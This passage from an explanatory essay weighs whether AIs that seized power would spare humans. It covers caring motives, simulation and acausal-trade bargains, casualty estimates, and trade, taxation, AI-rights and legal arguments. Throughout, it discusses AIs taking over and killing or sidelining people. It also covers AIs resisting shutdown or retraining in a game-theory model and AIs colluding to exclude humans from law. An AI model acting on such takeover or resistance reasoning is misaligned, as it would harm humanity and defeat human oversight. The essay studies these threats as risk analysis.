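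But humans would be asking to keep what they already had, not for a random gift. They already live on the Earth, so an AI that took over would have to do something about them. A closer comparison might be a developer whose new tower will put a cottage in permanent shade unless he spends another $77 on the design, which many developers would pay. One reader replied with an imagined speech in which a future AI asks why humans should get a planet when every earlier generation of AI could claim one too. Even a thousand such claims, at a billionth of the AI's resources each, would add up to only a millionth, so this objection works only if the AI had a very large number of claimants.

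Yudkowsky's arithmetic refutes the argument that an AI would spare humanity because the solar system is big, since its size gives the AI no motive to spare anyone. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which assumes that the AI has a slight motive to do so. Yudkowsky himself observes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted people alive could keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system. Whether an AI would want people alive, and in what way, remains an open question.

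### A slight preference or a small share

An AI might prefer a world with people in it but still be unwilling to give up resources for one. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

Even a tiny share of the reachable universe is an enormous amount of matter. By Ord's figure, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, or roughly three for every person alive. An AI that weighed each decision by what it gained and lost would wait a month only if it valued one human life more than about three stars.

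A reader of the Redwood version of the post describes an AI with milder feelings, which loses one point for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it uses. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but on Ord's figure it would lose that many in about a quarter of an hour.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent sets aside a small share of its resources for others however rich it becomes. He thinks this is common in people, and that even someone fairly utilitarian would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critic agrees that people often behave like this but considers it a poor model of an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Greenblatt's low estimates of the resources needed to spare humanity help his case only if the AI sets aside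 a share for others or values people very highly in absolute terms, and the second is hard to describe as slight concern.

### Concern left over from training

The simplest reason an AI might care about people, at least a little, is that its training taught it to. Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, give some weight to what weaker creatures want. Evolution was not directed towards that result. Companies train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which looks like a more direct push towards kindness than humans ever had. He also expects an AI to have a jumble of motives, as humans do, and having more separate motives makes it more likely that one of them is concern for people. He could accept an estimate as low as 50 per cent for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

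Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in their book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences so readily, but suppose that one did acquire a wish for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others. They argue that the other wishes would distort it. People who love nature might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to edit them. It might also grant every human wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. These examples are meant to show that an AI could care slightly about humans in many ways, very few of which people would like. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that such a preference would mostly not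 survive once the AI began to reflect on its goals and modify itself.

Christiano finds this picture of kindness strange. Someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else, without needing a deep theory of what the creature ultimately wants. Soares said their exchange had moved him somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them, though he was not sure where he would end up. Warping people instead of killing them would make little difference to Greenblatt's figures, because he counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone very different without their informed consent.

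The reader with the point-scoring AI gives this source of concern only about a 1 per cent chance, because he thinks training good enough to make an AI care about humans in the right way would also have prevented the takeover. That doesn't necessarily follow. A burglar's upbringing can stop him from killing the householder even if it didn't stop him from stealing, because sparing the householder requires a much smaller sacrifice than giving up burglary. Still, the AI would have to care about people who actually exist and what they want, devote some of its resources to them, and keep caring as it redesigns itself. Nobody has shown that training produces all of this, or that it can't.

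### Trade with aliens

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still keep them to sell to other civilisations, if it expected to meet any as it spread. Yudkowsky, who is scornful of most hopeful arguments, has raised the possibility that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

An AI would spare humans to sell them to aliens only if there are aliens within reach, some of them care about humans in particular, and the AI foresees the sale before it does anything irreversible. The reader who gives the training route a 1 per cent chance gives all dealings with aliens combined a 5 to 10 per cent chance. He thinks many kind aliens would be satisfied with a trillion other happy beings and would not mourn the humans.

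Even a successful sale might not save people's lives in the ordinary sense. Some buyers might pay for a living civilisation, others for an untouched scan of one as it was in the 2020s. Scans would suit the AI because it could store them indefinitely and still rebuild people later for a buyer who preferred them in the flesh. Greenblatt expects the highest bidders to care about what the humans themselves want, and doubts they would pay for something most humans regard as death. Another participant in the discussion thinks aliens might respect human wishes about as much as humans respect the wishes of trees.

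### Simulations and acausal trade

The remaining reasons are stranger, but Greenblatt gives them real weight. One is that an AI might suspect it was in a simulation. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Matolcsi gives a detailed version.

Suppose that humans somewhere do build an AI that shares their goals, and that they end up controlling many galaxies. They could use a small part of this wealth to simulate worlds like the present one, in which a misaligned AI is just taking over. If the simulated AI spares its humans, the people running the simulation reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, it gets at most a computer to live on. A young AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell which situation it is in. If *p* is the chance that it is in such a simulation, and sparing humans in the real world costs it one planet, an AI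 that wants as many planets as possible should spare them when:

10p > 1 − p

This is true whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the delay means that the AI gives up more than a planet by sparing humans, future humans can offer it more. An AI could eventually become clever enough to discover that it was not in a simulation, so Matolcsi asks it to bind itself permanently to leaving humans alone before it becomes much more intelligent.

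*Acausal trade* is an agreement between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events turn out every possible way in separate branches of reality, so humans might control their AIs in some branches and lose to them in others. Humans who kept control could give some of their planets to the kind of AI that won in other branches, provided that this AI spares the people there. Matolcsi regards this as basically the same deal as his simulations. But it requires more of the AI, which must care about what happens in a branch that it will never see or affect, even if it is certain that it is not in a simulation. An AI that wanted paperclips only in its own surroundings would gain nothing from the trade.

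Both deals require humans to win in some branches, and often enough to provide their side of the trade, which Soares doubts. If humanity were 75 coin-flips away from victory, it would win in only one branch in about 4 × 10²², and the winners could barely secure one star for the losers even by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is that of any civilisation roughly like ours winning, going back perhaps 200 years, and that this chance is unlikely to be so small.

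The winners must also want to keep their promise once they are safe. Matolcsi's readers pointed out that nobody today can bind people who will live millions of years from now. He agrees, but compares his plan to a child's promise to spend one hundred-millionth of a future fortune on toy figures. He thinks a child who grew up to be rich would usually keep that promise.

A harder objection is that a victorious AI could also run simulations, using little compute, in which young AIs get nothing for sparing people. If AIs won far more often than humans, they would have far more resources and could run more simulations. The reader who raised this thinks that humanity's share of any bargain would end up in proportion to its chance of winning, however many simulations each side ran, and that the share might amount to a year of survival instead of a billion. Matolcsi accepts this in theory for perfect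 reasoners but suspects that the first AI to take over may be less sophisticated. His plan therefore works best on an AI that is clever enough to take the simulation seriously but not to see how others could use the same tactic.

### How Greenblatt reaches one in four

Greenblatt adds up these possibilities in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. His numbers are guesses, but they help show which assumptions matter. They are all conditional on a takeover by misaligned AIs, and he counts humanity as extinct if the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

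He begins with death from industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from any of the sources above, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive fails to save them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to 70 per cent. He allows for three kinds of failure:

- **Impatience.** An AI that valued this month far more than later ones might refuse even a short delay. Greenblatt notes that most such AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover in the first place and more reason to accept deals with humans.
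- **Competition.** The cost of a billionth is a cost to all the AIs together. If several were racing for territory and could not agree to slow down, one that paused to build shelters might lose a large part of its share to the others. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- **Neglect.** The AIs might sincerely prefer to keep people alive and never get round to it. Large human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.

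There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care a good deal about people, which would overcome most of these obstacles. That lowers the 20 per cent to about 15 and raises the chance of rescue to about 72 per cent. Some AIs might also not want to expand rapidly. Greenblatt ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes of death.

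| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die, extinction included |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average, on the same condition |

Adding the probabilities of each cause gives a 24 per cent chance of extinction, and treating the causes as independent gives about 22 per cent. Greenblatt rounds to 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points and brings the expected toll to about half of humanity. Christiano similarly gives a takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions.

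Slight concern does little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself. An AI unsure of winning could lose the whole future, and would not risk that for a preference worth a billionth as much. This danger is greatest while the AIs are still weak, as Christiano also argued. Greenblatt draws some comfort from human coups, which usually kill a small part of the population. A reader replied that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI might want neither.

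Greenblatt has since become slightly more pessimistic. In the later discussion, he estimates a 35 per cent or so chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on them. If AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome, he puts the chance that trade would be a sufficient incentive at 75 per cent. If these two motives were independent and the conditions for trade held, there would be about an 84 per cent chance that at least one applied, close to his original 85. But the conditions may fail, and he accepts that the two are correlated, because evidence that humans would not bother to rescue other humans would count against both. He now puts the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent.

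### Higher estimates

Greenblatt's conclusion depends mostly on his estimate of an 85 per cent chance that the AI would care at least slightly about humans. The reader who goes through the sources of concern one by one puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and his separate figures add up to between 7 and 12 per cent. If 12 per cent replaces 85 in Greenblatt's method, industrial expansion kills most people in about nine out of ten takeovers. The two men agree about most of the reasoning and almost all of what sparing humans would require, so they disagree mainly about the psychology of a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

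John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt on this point. He expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of humanity, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. If AI takes over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

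Levin doubts the middle outcomes, in which only some people die, for several reasons. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would then have a motive to wipe them out. Human defences also tend to fail all at once, as when a pandemic fills the hospitals and the death rate suddenly jumps. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while only a few kill something like a third or a half. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, since present AIs that defy people often seem to have lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona.

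The point about resistance is strongest for an AI that has only just gained the upper hand, and Greenblatt already counts the resulting deaths as part of the takeover. An AI with effectively all power would have little to fear from desperate people. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, while an AI that wanted some people alive could arrange it.

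Levin's 89 per cent also seems to depend on how a takeover is defined. Counting the whole 63 per cent as no takeover, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the average middle case, gives (29 + 4) / 37, or about 0.89. That definition would rule out a takeover that killed almost nobody, which Christiano and Greenblatt think is one of the outcomes most worth taking seriously.

### Life after being spared

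Slight concern would not keep humans in charge, whoever is right about the death toll. An AI that cared just enough to build shelters could ruin everything outside them, leaving people sidelined. One that cared somewhat more might protect people by leaving the Earth habitable and ensuring that they lived well. In both cases the AI would decide how much to give them. Greenblatt says that humans would be disempowered even without extinction, and that the future would probably be much worse as a result.

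Matolcsi's terms are more generous than most. He asks the AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years and to interfere only to prevent disasters. People could run their own towns and raise their children as they liked, but if they voted to build a rival superintelligence, the AI would stop them. One of Yudkowsky's readers says that humans in such a world would be pets at best, because their choices would no longer affect the course of civilisation. Another replies that being a happy pet is better than being dead.

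Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a cosmic tragedy if humanity lost all but a billionth of the universe, even if everyone now alive survived. Matolcsi objects that they also warn parents that AI will kill their children. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider the children's survival secondary to the loss of the galaxies, they should say so.

He does describe one bargain that might give humans more than survival. An AI that wanted only to stay in existence, or to finish some limited task, would have little use for the rest of the universe. Future humans could guarantee its safety in the real world if, in the simulation, it built a successor aligned with humanity and handed over power. The AI would agree for its own protection, even if it cared nothing for people. Humans would then be in charge only if the successor obeyed them rather than merely looked after them.

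## The case that trade and law would give AIs a reason to leave humans in place

Christiano and Greenblatt hope that AIs would care about people at least a little, but some economists and legal scholars think humans could live alongside AIs that did not care about them at all. The AIs might profit from trading with people, or need a legal system that also protected people. On this view, AIs' goals matter less than what they would gain or lose by taking what humans have.

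### How the weaker side can gain from trade

A party has a *comparative advantage* in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. It can have this advantage even if the partner is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 computer chips or clean 20 solar panels in an hour, while a person can make 1 chip or clean 10 panels.

| | Chips per hour | Panels per hour | Chips given up for each clean panel |
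|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it loses a lot of chips whenever it stops to clean panels. Suppose it needs 20 panels cleaned and offers the person one chip for each. She finishes in two hours and earns 20 chips, when she could have made only 2 in that time. The AI uses the hour it saves to make 100 chips. After paying her, it has 80 more chips than if it had done the cleaning itself. Both sides would gain at any price between a tenth of a chip and 5 chips per panel.

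Progress in AI could even raise the most the AI would pay the person. If it learned to make 1,000 chips an hour but could still clean only 20 panels in that time, it would gain from hiring the person at any price below 50 chips per panel. This is the basis for the hope that people would still find paid work after AIs had surpassed them at every task.

But someone can gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on. At one chip per panel, the person earns 80 chips in an eight-hour day, ten times what she could make alone. If a day's food costs 120 chips, because AIs would pay that much to use the farmland for solar panels, she still starves. The economist Noah Smith, who argues that comparative advantage could preserve human jobs, accepts that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for land and for the electricity that runs farm machinery.

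The example also assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it could start another copy of itself for 2 chips an hour, that copy could clean 20 panels an hour, at a tenth of a chip each. If the person charged less than that, she would earn less than she would by making chips on her own. Hardware might stay scarce, since AIs could presumably always use more of it, and then even extra copies would have more valuable work to do than cleaning panels. But AIs short of hardware would also want the land and electricity that people need.

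Humans must also have something to sell that AIs want. People might go on paying each other for therapy and handmade furniture, but an AI that wanted neither would gain nothing from keeping therapists and carpenters alive.

### When taking pays better than trading

Comparative advantage shows that both sides do better by trading than by having nothing to do with each other. A much stronger party can also rob the weaker one, and it will do better by robbery if

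G − C > V

where G is the expected gain from taking what the other side has, C is the cost of the conflict, and V is the value of continuing to trade. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, describes nearly the same condition in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. At first glance, she writes, a creature with the power to take people's property would do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything people might produce with it. She thinks this could become true soon after AIs overtake humans, although she doubts that the reasoning still holds when there are many AIs and many people.

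Suppose a valley is worth 1,000 to an AI as a site for data centres, and trade with the villagers there is worth 300. If removing them by force would use resources worth 800, the AI would gain only 200, less than it gets from trade, so it would trade. If better weapons cut the resources needed to 100, it would gain 900, so it would take the valley. Greater capability would probably reduce the resources needed for conflict and make land more useful to the AI. It could raise or lower the value of trade, depending on whether the AI found new uses for the villagers or built machines to replace them.

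Trade and seizure have sometimes gone on together in human history. European colonists in North America traded with Native Americans on a large scale, especially in furs and deerskins, and for a time Massachusetts accepted wampum, a kind of shell bead, as legal currency. The colonists and their descendants profited from this trade, but they wanted the land more and took most of the continent.

### Ants, dogs and bees

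People who expect AIs to take rather than trade often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the usual explanation that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything worth buying. If people could hire ants, she argues, the ants could clean the insides of pipes, dig tunnels, guard crops against other insects and carry glue to cracks that no human hand can reach. People cannot get this work by force, and killing the ants yields at best some dirt and a few crumbs.

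Grace also estimates what the ants would charge. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, so she guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants might take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, which is about 70 grams a day. She thinks that outweighs the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, compared with around $35 an hour for a human cleaner in the United States.

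Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Even a very simple agreement would help both sides, such as people putting a plate of honey in the garden if all the ants left the kitchen. Ants may also have no concept of payment, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so communication would not be an obstacle to trade between them. Even humans with no useful skills could offer to get out of the way, which would save the AIs the trouble of killing them.

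She concedes that the comparison is also too favorable to humans in one respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything that people can. Humans would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans. She denies only that this must happen as soon as AIs become very powerful, and she expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

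One reader replied that humans already communicate with many animals and still don't trade with them. A dog that stars in films may earn millions for its trainer, but it gets only a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears. If dogs are uncooperative, people breed more cooperative ones. The Syrian wild ass, which was less cooperative than the horse, is extinct. Another reader answered that communication with dogs is still poor. She would give her dog extra treats if it stopped eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but she can't explain the offer to it.

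If dogs and their owners could communicate better, they could make more bargains, but the owner would still set the terms because a dog cannot take its services elsewhere. People who could talk to AIs might be in the same position if they had no other employer and no way to support themselves.

A similar dispute concerns mosquitoes. If mosquitoes could keep an agreement, people might supply them with stored animal blood in return for an end to biting, which might be cheaper than trying to exterminate them. But people would have to supply the blood forever, while they would pay for extermination only once. An AI that expected to last for millions of years could make the same comparison between removing humans once and leaving them their land indefinitely.

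Some optimists look instead to *mutualism*, a relationship in which two species benefit each other without needing to bargain. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, so they have learned to leave the young alone. The two species can also be very unequal in power. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees, but protect them because they pollinate crops. An AI might likewise preserve humans for a benefit it already gets from them or thinks they might provide later.

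The bees are safe because pollination would be hard to replace. Working horses lost that protection once engines could do their work. But beekeepers decide where the hives stand and how much honey to leave in them. Mutualism could therefore give AIs a reason to keep people alive and healthy, but not to let people make the decisions.

### A self-interested ruler

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, doubts that even an all-powerful AI would take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. In his starting case, governments can punish theft, and the AI buys the zinc as long as punishing a theft would hurt people less than ignoring it. He then weakens humanity's position step by step.

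**Rival AIs.** Suppose that no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the areas nearby. If the local AI steals everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets in a year by stealing everything, T what it gets by skimming, and s what it gets in each later year if people have left. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and that T is larger than s, and he shows that the AI will skim if

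δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, stealing might bring in 10 tonnes of zinc this year and 4 tonnes a year after that, while skimming brings in 7 tonnes every year. The AI will skim if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. It never pays for zinc, because even stealing 4 tonnes a year is worth more to it than buying honestly. Competition between AIs gives people some protection if they can leave and the rival AIs don't join forces. It protects their land much less, because people who leave can't take a zinc mine with them.

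**A single AI with humans trapped.** If people have nowhere to go, the AI can tax them instead of skimming. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce. If the AI takes everything, people will have no reason to make much zinc next year, so its own income will fall. The same inequality applies, but T is now the tax and s is the little that people produce after the AI has robbed them.

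Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan. He thinks it would therefore rule as a "rational autocrat" and might limit its own powers, for example by promising a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. He warns against the proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, because a short-sighted AI would have less reason to preserve its tax base. Even if the AI enslaved people, he argues, a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and schooling if these increased output, and would avoid pointless cruelty.

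A life like that belongs in the sidelined outcome, because the AI would provide schools and hospitals only while they paid for themselves. The result also depends on s being smaller than T. If the AI could take the mines, staff them with machines and get 9 tonnes a year, compared with 7 in tax, patience would give it more reason to replace the humans, because it would care more about the extra 2 tonnes in every future year. Thompson argues in a footnote that humans would keep a comparative advantage in work like mining, because the AI could better use its processing power for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines. His optimism about a monopolist AI therefore depends on human labour remaining worth more than the resources it uses up.

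**Refusal to produce.** In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no stake in their future. If they mine a lot of zinc, it will steal the lot. They can respond by producing only enough for themselves, because nobody can steal zinc that people have not yet produced. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. It pays if

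β ≥ I / E

where β is the value it puts on later zinc compared with zinc now, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and E is what the purchased zinc would be worth to it now. If I is 6 and E is 8, the AI will pay as long as waiting reduces the value of the zinc by no more than a quarter. The humans will keep their side of the bargain because otherwise the AI would seize what little they had.

Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits and producers in precolonial West Central Africa. But a bandit who could run the farms himself would have less need to pay the farmers. Thompson's model assumes that the AI can neither dig the ore itself nor force people to dig it. If it could do either, people would gain much less bargaining power by refusing to produce.

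According to Thompson, humanity faces the worst outcome only if three conditions hold together:

- Humans cannot credibly punish the AI.
- They cannot escape to a rival.
- The AI is short-sighted.

The example with the machines suggests that a very bad outcome could also arise if humans cannot punish the AI or escape, and the AI no longer gains from keeping them. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, such as through pollution, and suggests that people could bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that can already get everything it wants without them.

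### Rights for AIs

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, consider an earlier period, when AIs are strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to be sure of winning. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that present law would push humans and AIs into conflict because it treats AIs as the property of the companies that make them. If an AI's goals overlapped with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent. The AI would have reason to resist, and if it did, the police and perhaps the army would help the owner.

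They model the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. The numbers only rank the outcomes for each side by how well it achieves its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
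|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because AIs that already expected to be shut down would have nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans could still make AIs work for them but had to treat them better, so that obedient AIs got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. AIs would then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans would do better by using them than by leaving them alone.

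But this peace would be fragile. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would no longer be enough to share, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience and the humans more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, a total of more than 4,000. Humans would also be tempted to take back a right they had given up so much to grant, especially if they expected AIs to grow stronger and wanted to strike first.

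Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wronged them. An AI might sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use on its own projects. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts like this one, but a treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a suit. Billions of small bargains could make each side's survival more valuable to the other than victory. AIs with wealth would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter them.

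Adding trade to the table shows how this might work. Suppose that each year of trade is worth 300 to each side, and that both care as much about later years as about this one. After seven years, peace would have brought each side 3,000 + 7 × 300 = 5,100, which is more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, but a side that expected an attack would still do better by fighting, so the fear of betrayal would remain.

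In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations and nation-states, which are also powerful and not human. The comparison makes the proposal less strange, but humans run corporations and states, and courts can fine or imprison those people. An AI that could copy itself to another country might be harder to punish.

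The proposal might also stop working once an AI could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They think this point could come long after AIs surpass humans at most tasks, because comparative advantage might give even a superintelligence a reason to keep trading. Peace would therefore depend on the value of human work to AIs, which is uncertain, as in the case of Thompson's autocrat. If AIs used their rights to buy up land and power stations, trade might also help them reach the point where they no longer need it.

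Their proposal leaves humans with more authority than any other in this debate, at least at first. They think AIs would probably not need political rights, so people would still elect legislatures and appoint judges. This might not last, because AIs that owned much of the economy could have strong reasons to want a say in how people taxed it.

### Law as the AIs' own protection

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a reason for AIs to respect human property that would not depend on human labour. He wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought it mattered more that robots obeyed the law. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices and safety from theft, and would hardly care how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values.

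While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, Hanson wants law-abiding robots that are as capable as possible, because they will be good trading partners. Later, when people have few skills to offer, he expects humanity to live on its savings, like a retiree. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. In an immensely rich economy, even a small income from property might buy a comfortable life, though not a central role in the world.

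This avoids the problem of the person who cannot earn enough by cleaning panels. If she owned a few of the panels, she could live on what AIs paid for the electricity and would gain as their economy grew. But someone with no property would get nothing from the arrangement unless others shared theirs or the law provided for them.

One reader asked why people should not also give robots other good values if they could build them to value the law. Hanson's argument can still hold, because an AI does not have to value the law for its own sake. It might obey because the other AIs would punish it for stealing.

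Grace at first thought it unlikely that law could protect people from far more powerful AIs, but then partly changed her mind. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must persuade most of the powerful members to break that promise together, and approaching each possible ally is dangerous because they might report the plot.

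Even a successful robbery of humans would set a precedent, giving weaker AIs reason to fear that they would be next. They might therefore defend human property to protect their own. Grace thinks neither of these reasons depends on human kindness. She accepts that compassion may also help keep present societies stable, and that AIs might lack it. As a partial test, she looks at people whom many others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Societies often treat these people terribly, but she thinks these groups usually do much better than they would without any law. She has not studied the question in detail.

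Her argument requires that no single AI, or closely allied group, be stronger than everyone else combined. Such an AI would already have its majority and would not need to obey any law. A million copies with the same goals might count as one AI, since they would have little reason to fear one another. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, which they suggest could be accurate if the first human-level system were copied many times. In that case, Salib and Goldstein's bargain might still work while humans remained useful and dangerous, but Hanson's AIs would not need law among themselves.

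### Whether AIs could keep the law to themselves

Even if AIs did need law among themselves, they might exclude humans from it. Grace sees this as the main danger. A conspiracy against a random tenth of the population is hard to organise because nobody knows who will join. A rule that protects AIs but not humans is easy for every AI to understand, so each could expect the others to follow it without a risky secret conversation. Such a rule would also weaken the fear of precedent, since the weaker AIs might regard robbing humans as a special case that gave nobody a reason to rob AIs next.

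Human law has often protected one group while excluding another. In the American South before the Civil War, slaveholders could enforce contracts against one another and sue over stolen goods, while enslaved people had almost no legal rights and could be bought and sold. The system lasted for generations, even though enslaved people were of the same species as their owners and did valuable work for them. AIs could probably recognise one another at least as reliably as slaveholders did, and might have less use for the people they excluded.

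Grace's remedy is to make the line between humans and AIs hard to draw. She wants many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between them. She thinks it would be a terrible mistake to start with separate legal systems for humans and AIs. Present law comes close to that mistake because it treats AIs as property that humans can own. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would bring both groups under the same contract and property law while humans still controlled the courts.

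A shared legal code would make it harder for AIs to exclude humans. If a human and an AI owned a factory together and had borrowed from a dozen other AIs to build it, seizing the human's half might also ruin the lenders. The lenders would then defend her property for their own sake. But over time AIs could buy her out, and they might do less and less business with people as human skills became less useful. The more separate the human and AI economies became, the less a rule that excluded humans would disrupt the AIs' affairs.

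If AIs came to control lawmaking, they could also take what people owned without breaking the law. They might tax any land that produced less than a data centre would, whether humans or AIs owned it. Grace's argument covers open discrimination, because she counts a new law that allowed theft from one group as a breach of the old agreement. A tax that applied to everyone would be less likely to alarm the weaker AIs, even if humans were the only owners who could not afford to pay it. People living on their savings under such a law could be comfortable as long as the AIs left it unchanged, but they would not be in charge unless they could change it themselves.

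## The case that greater intelligence brings moral concern

The hopes that rest on trade and law allow for AIs that never care about people. A more optimistic view is that sufficiently intelligent AIs would come to care, because they would work out that they ought to. On this view, cruelty and indifference are partly failures of understanding, and a mind that understood everything else would understand this too. The argument has four premises:

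1. Some moral truths, or reasons for action, hold for every thinking being.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. It would act on what it discovered.
4. These truths would tell it to protect weaker beings, including humans.

If all four are true, AIs would protect humans even if developers had not tried to give them good goals. But humans might not be in charge, because an AI that knew what was right would have little reason to take orders from people who didn't.

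### Reasoning towards morality

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that reason alone leads to morality. In his view, any agent with goals must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary, because it can achieve nothing without them, and so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with goals, so it contradicts itself unless it grants the same right to all other such agents. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would need to stay free and undamaged to do so. On Gewirth's reasoning, it would have to respect the freedom and well-being of humans.

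The argument's weak step is going from needing something to claiming a right to it. A burglar needs an empty house, but he doesn't have to believe anyone owes him one. The AI could likewise defend its freedom without claiming a right to it, and the argument would then give it no reason to grant humans that right.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. J. L. Mackie held that there are no objective moral values, partly because such values would have to motivate everyone who learned of them, which would make them unlike anything else in the universe. If he was right, a superintelligence would have no moral truths to discover, and its intelligence would only make it better at achieving the goals it already had. Bostrom's objection is more damaging because it applies even if moral truths exist.

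### The orthogonality thesis

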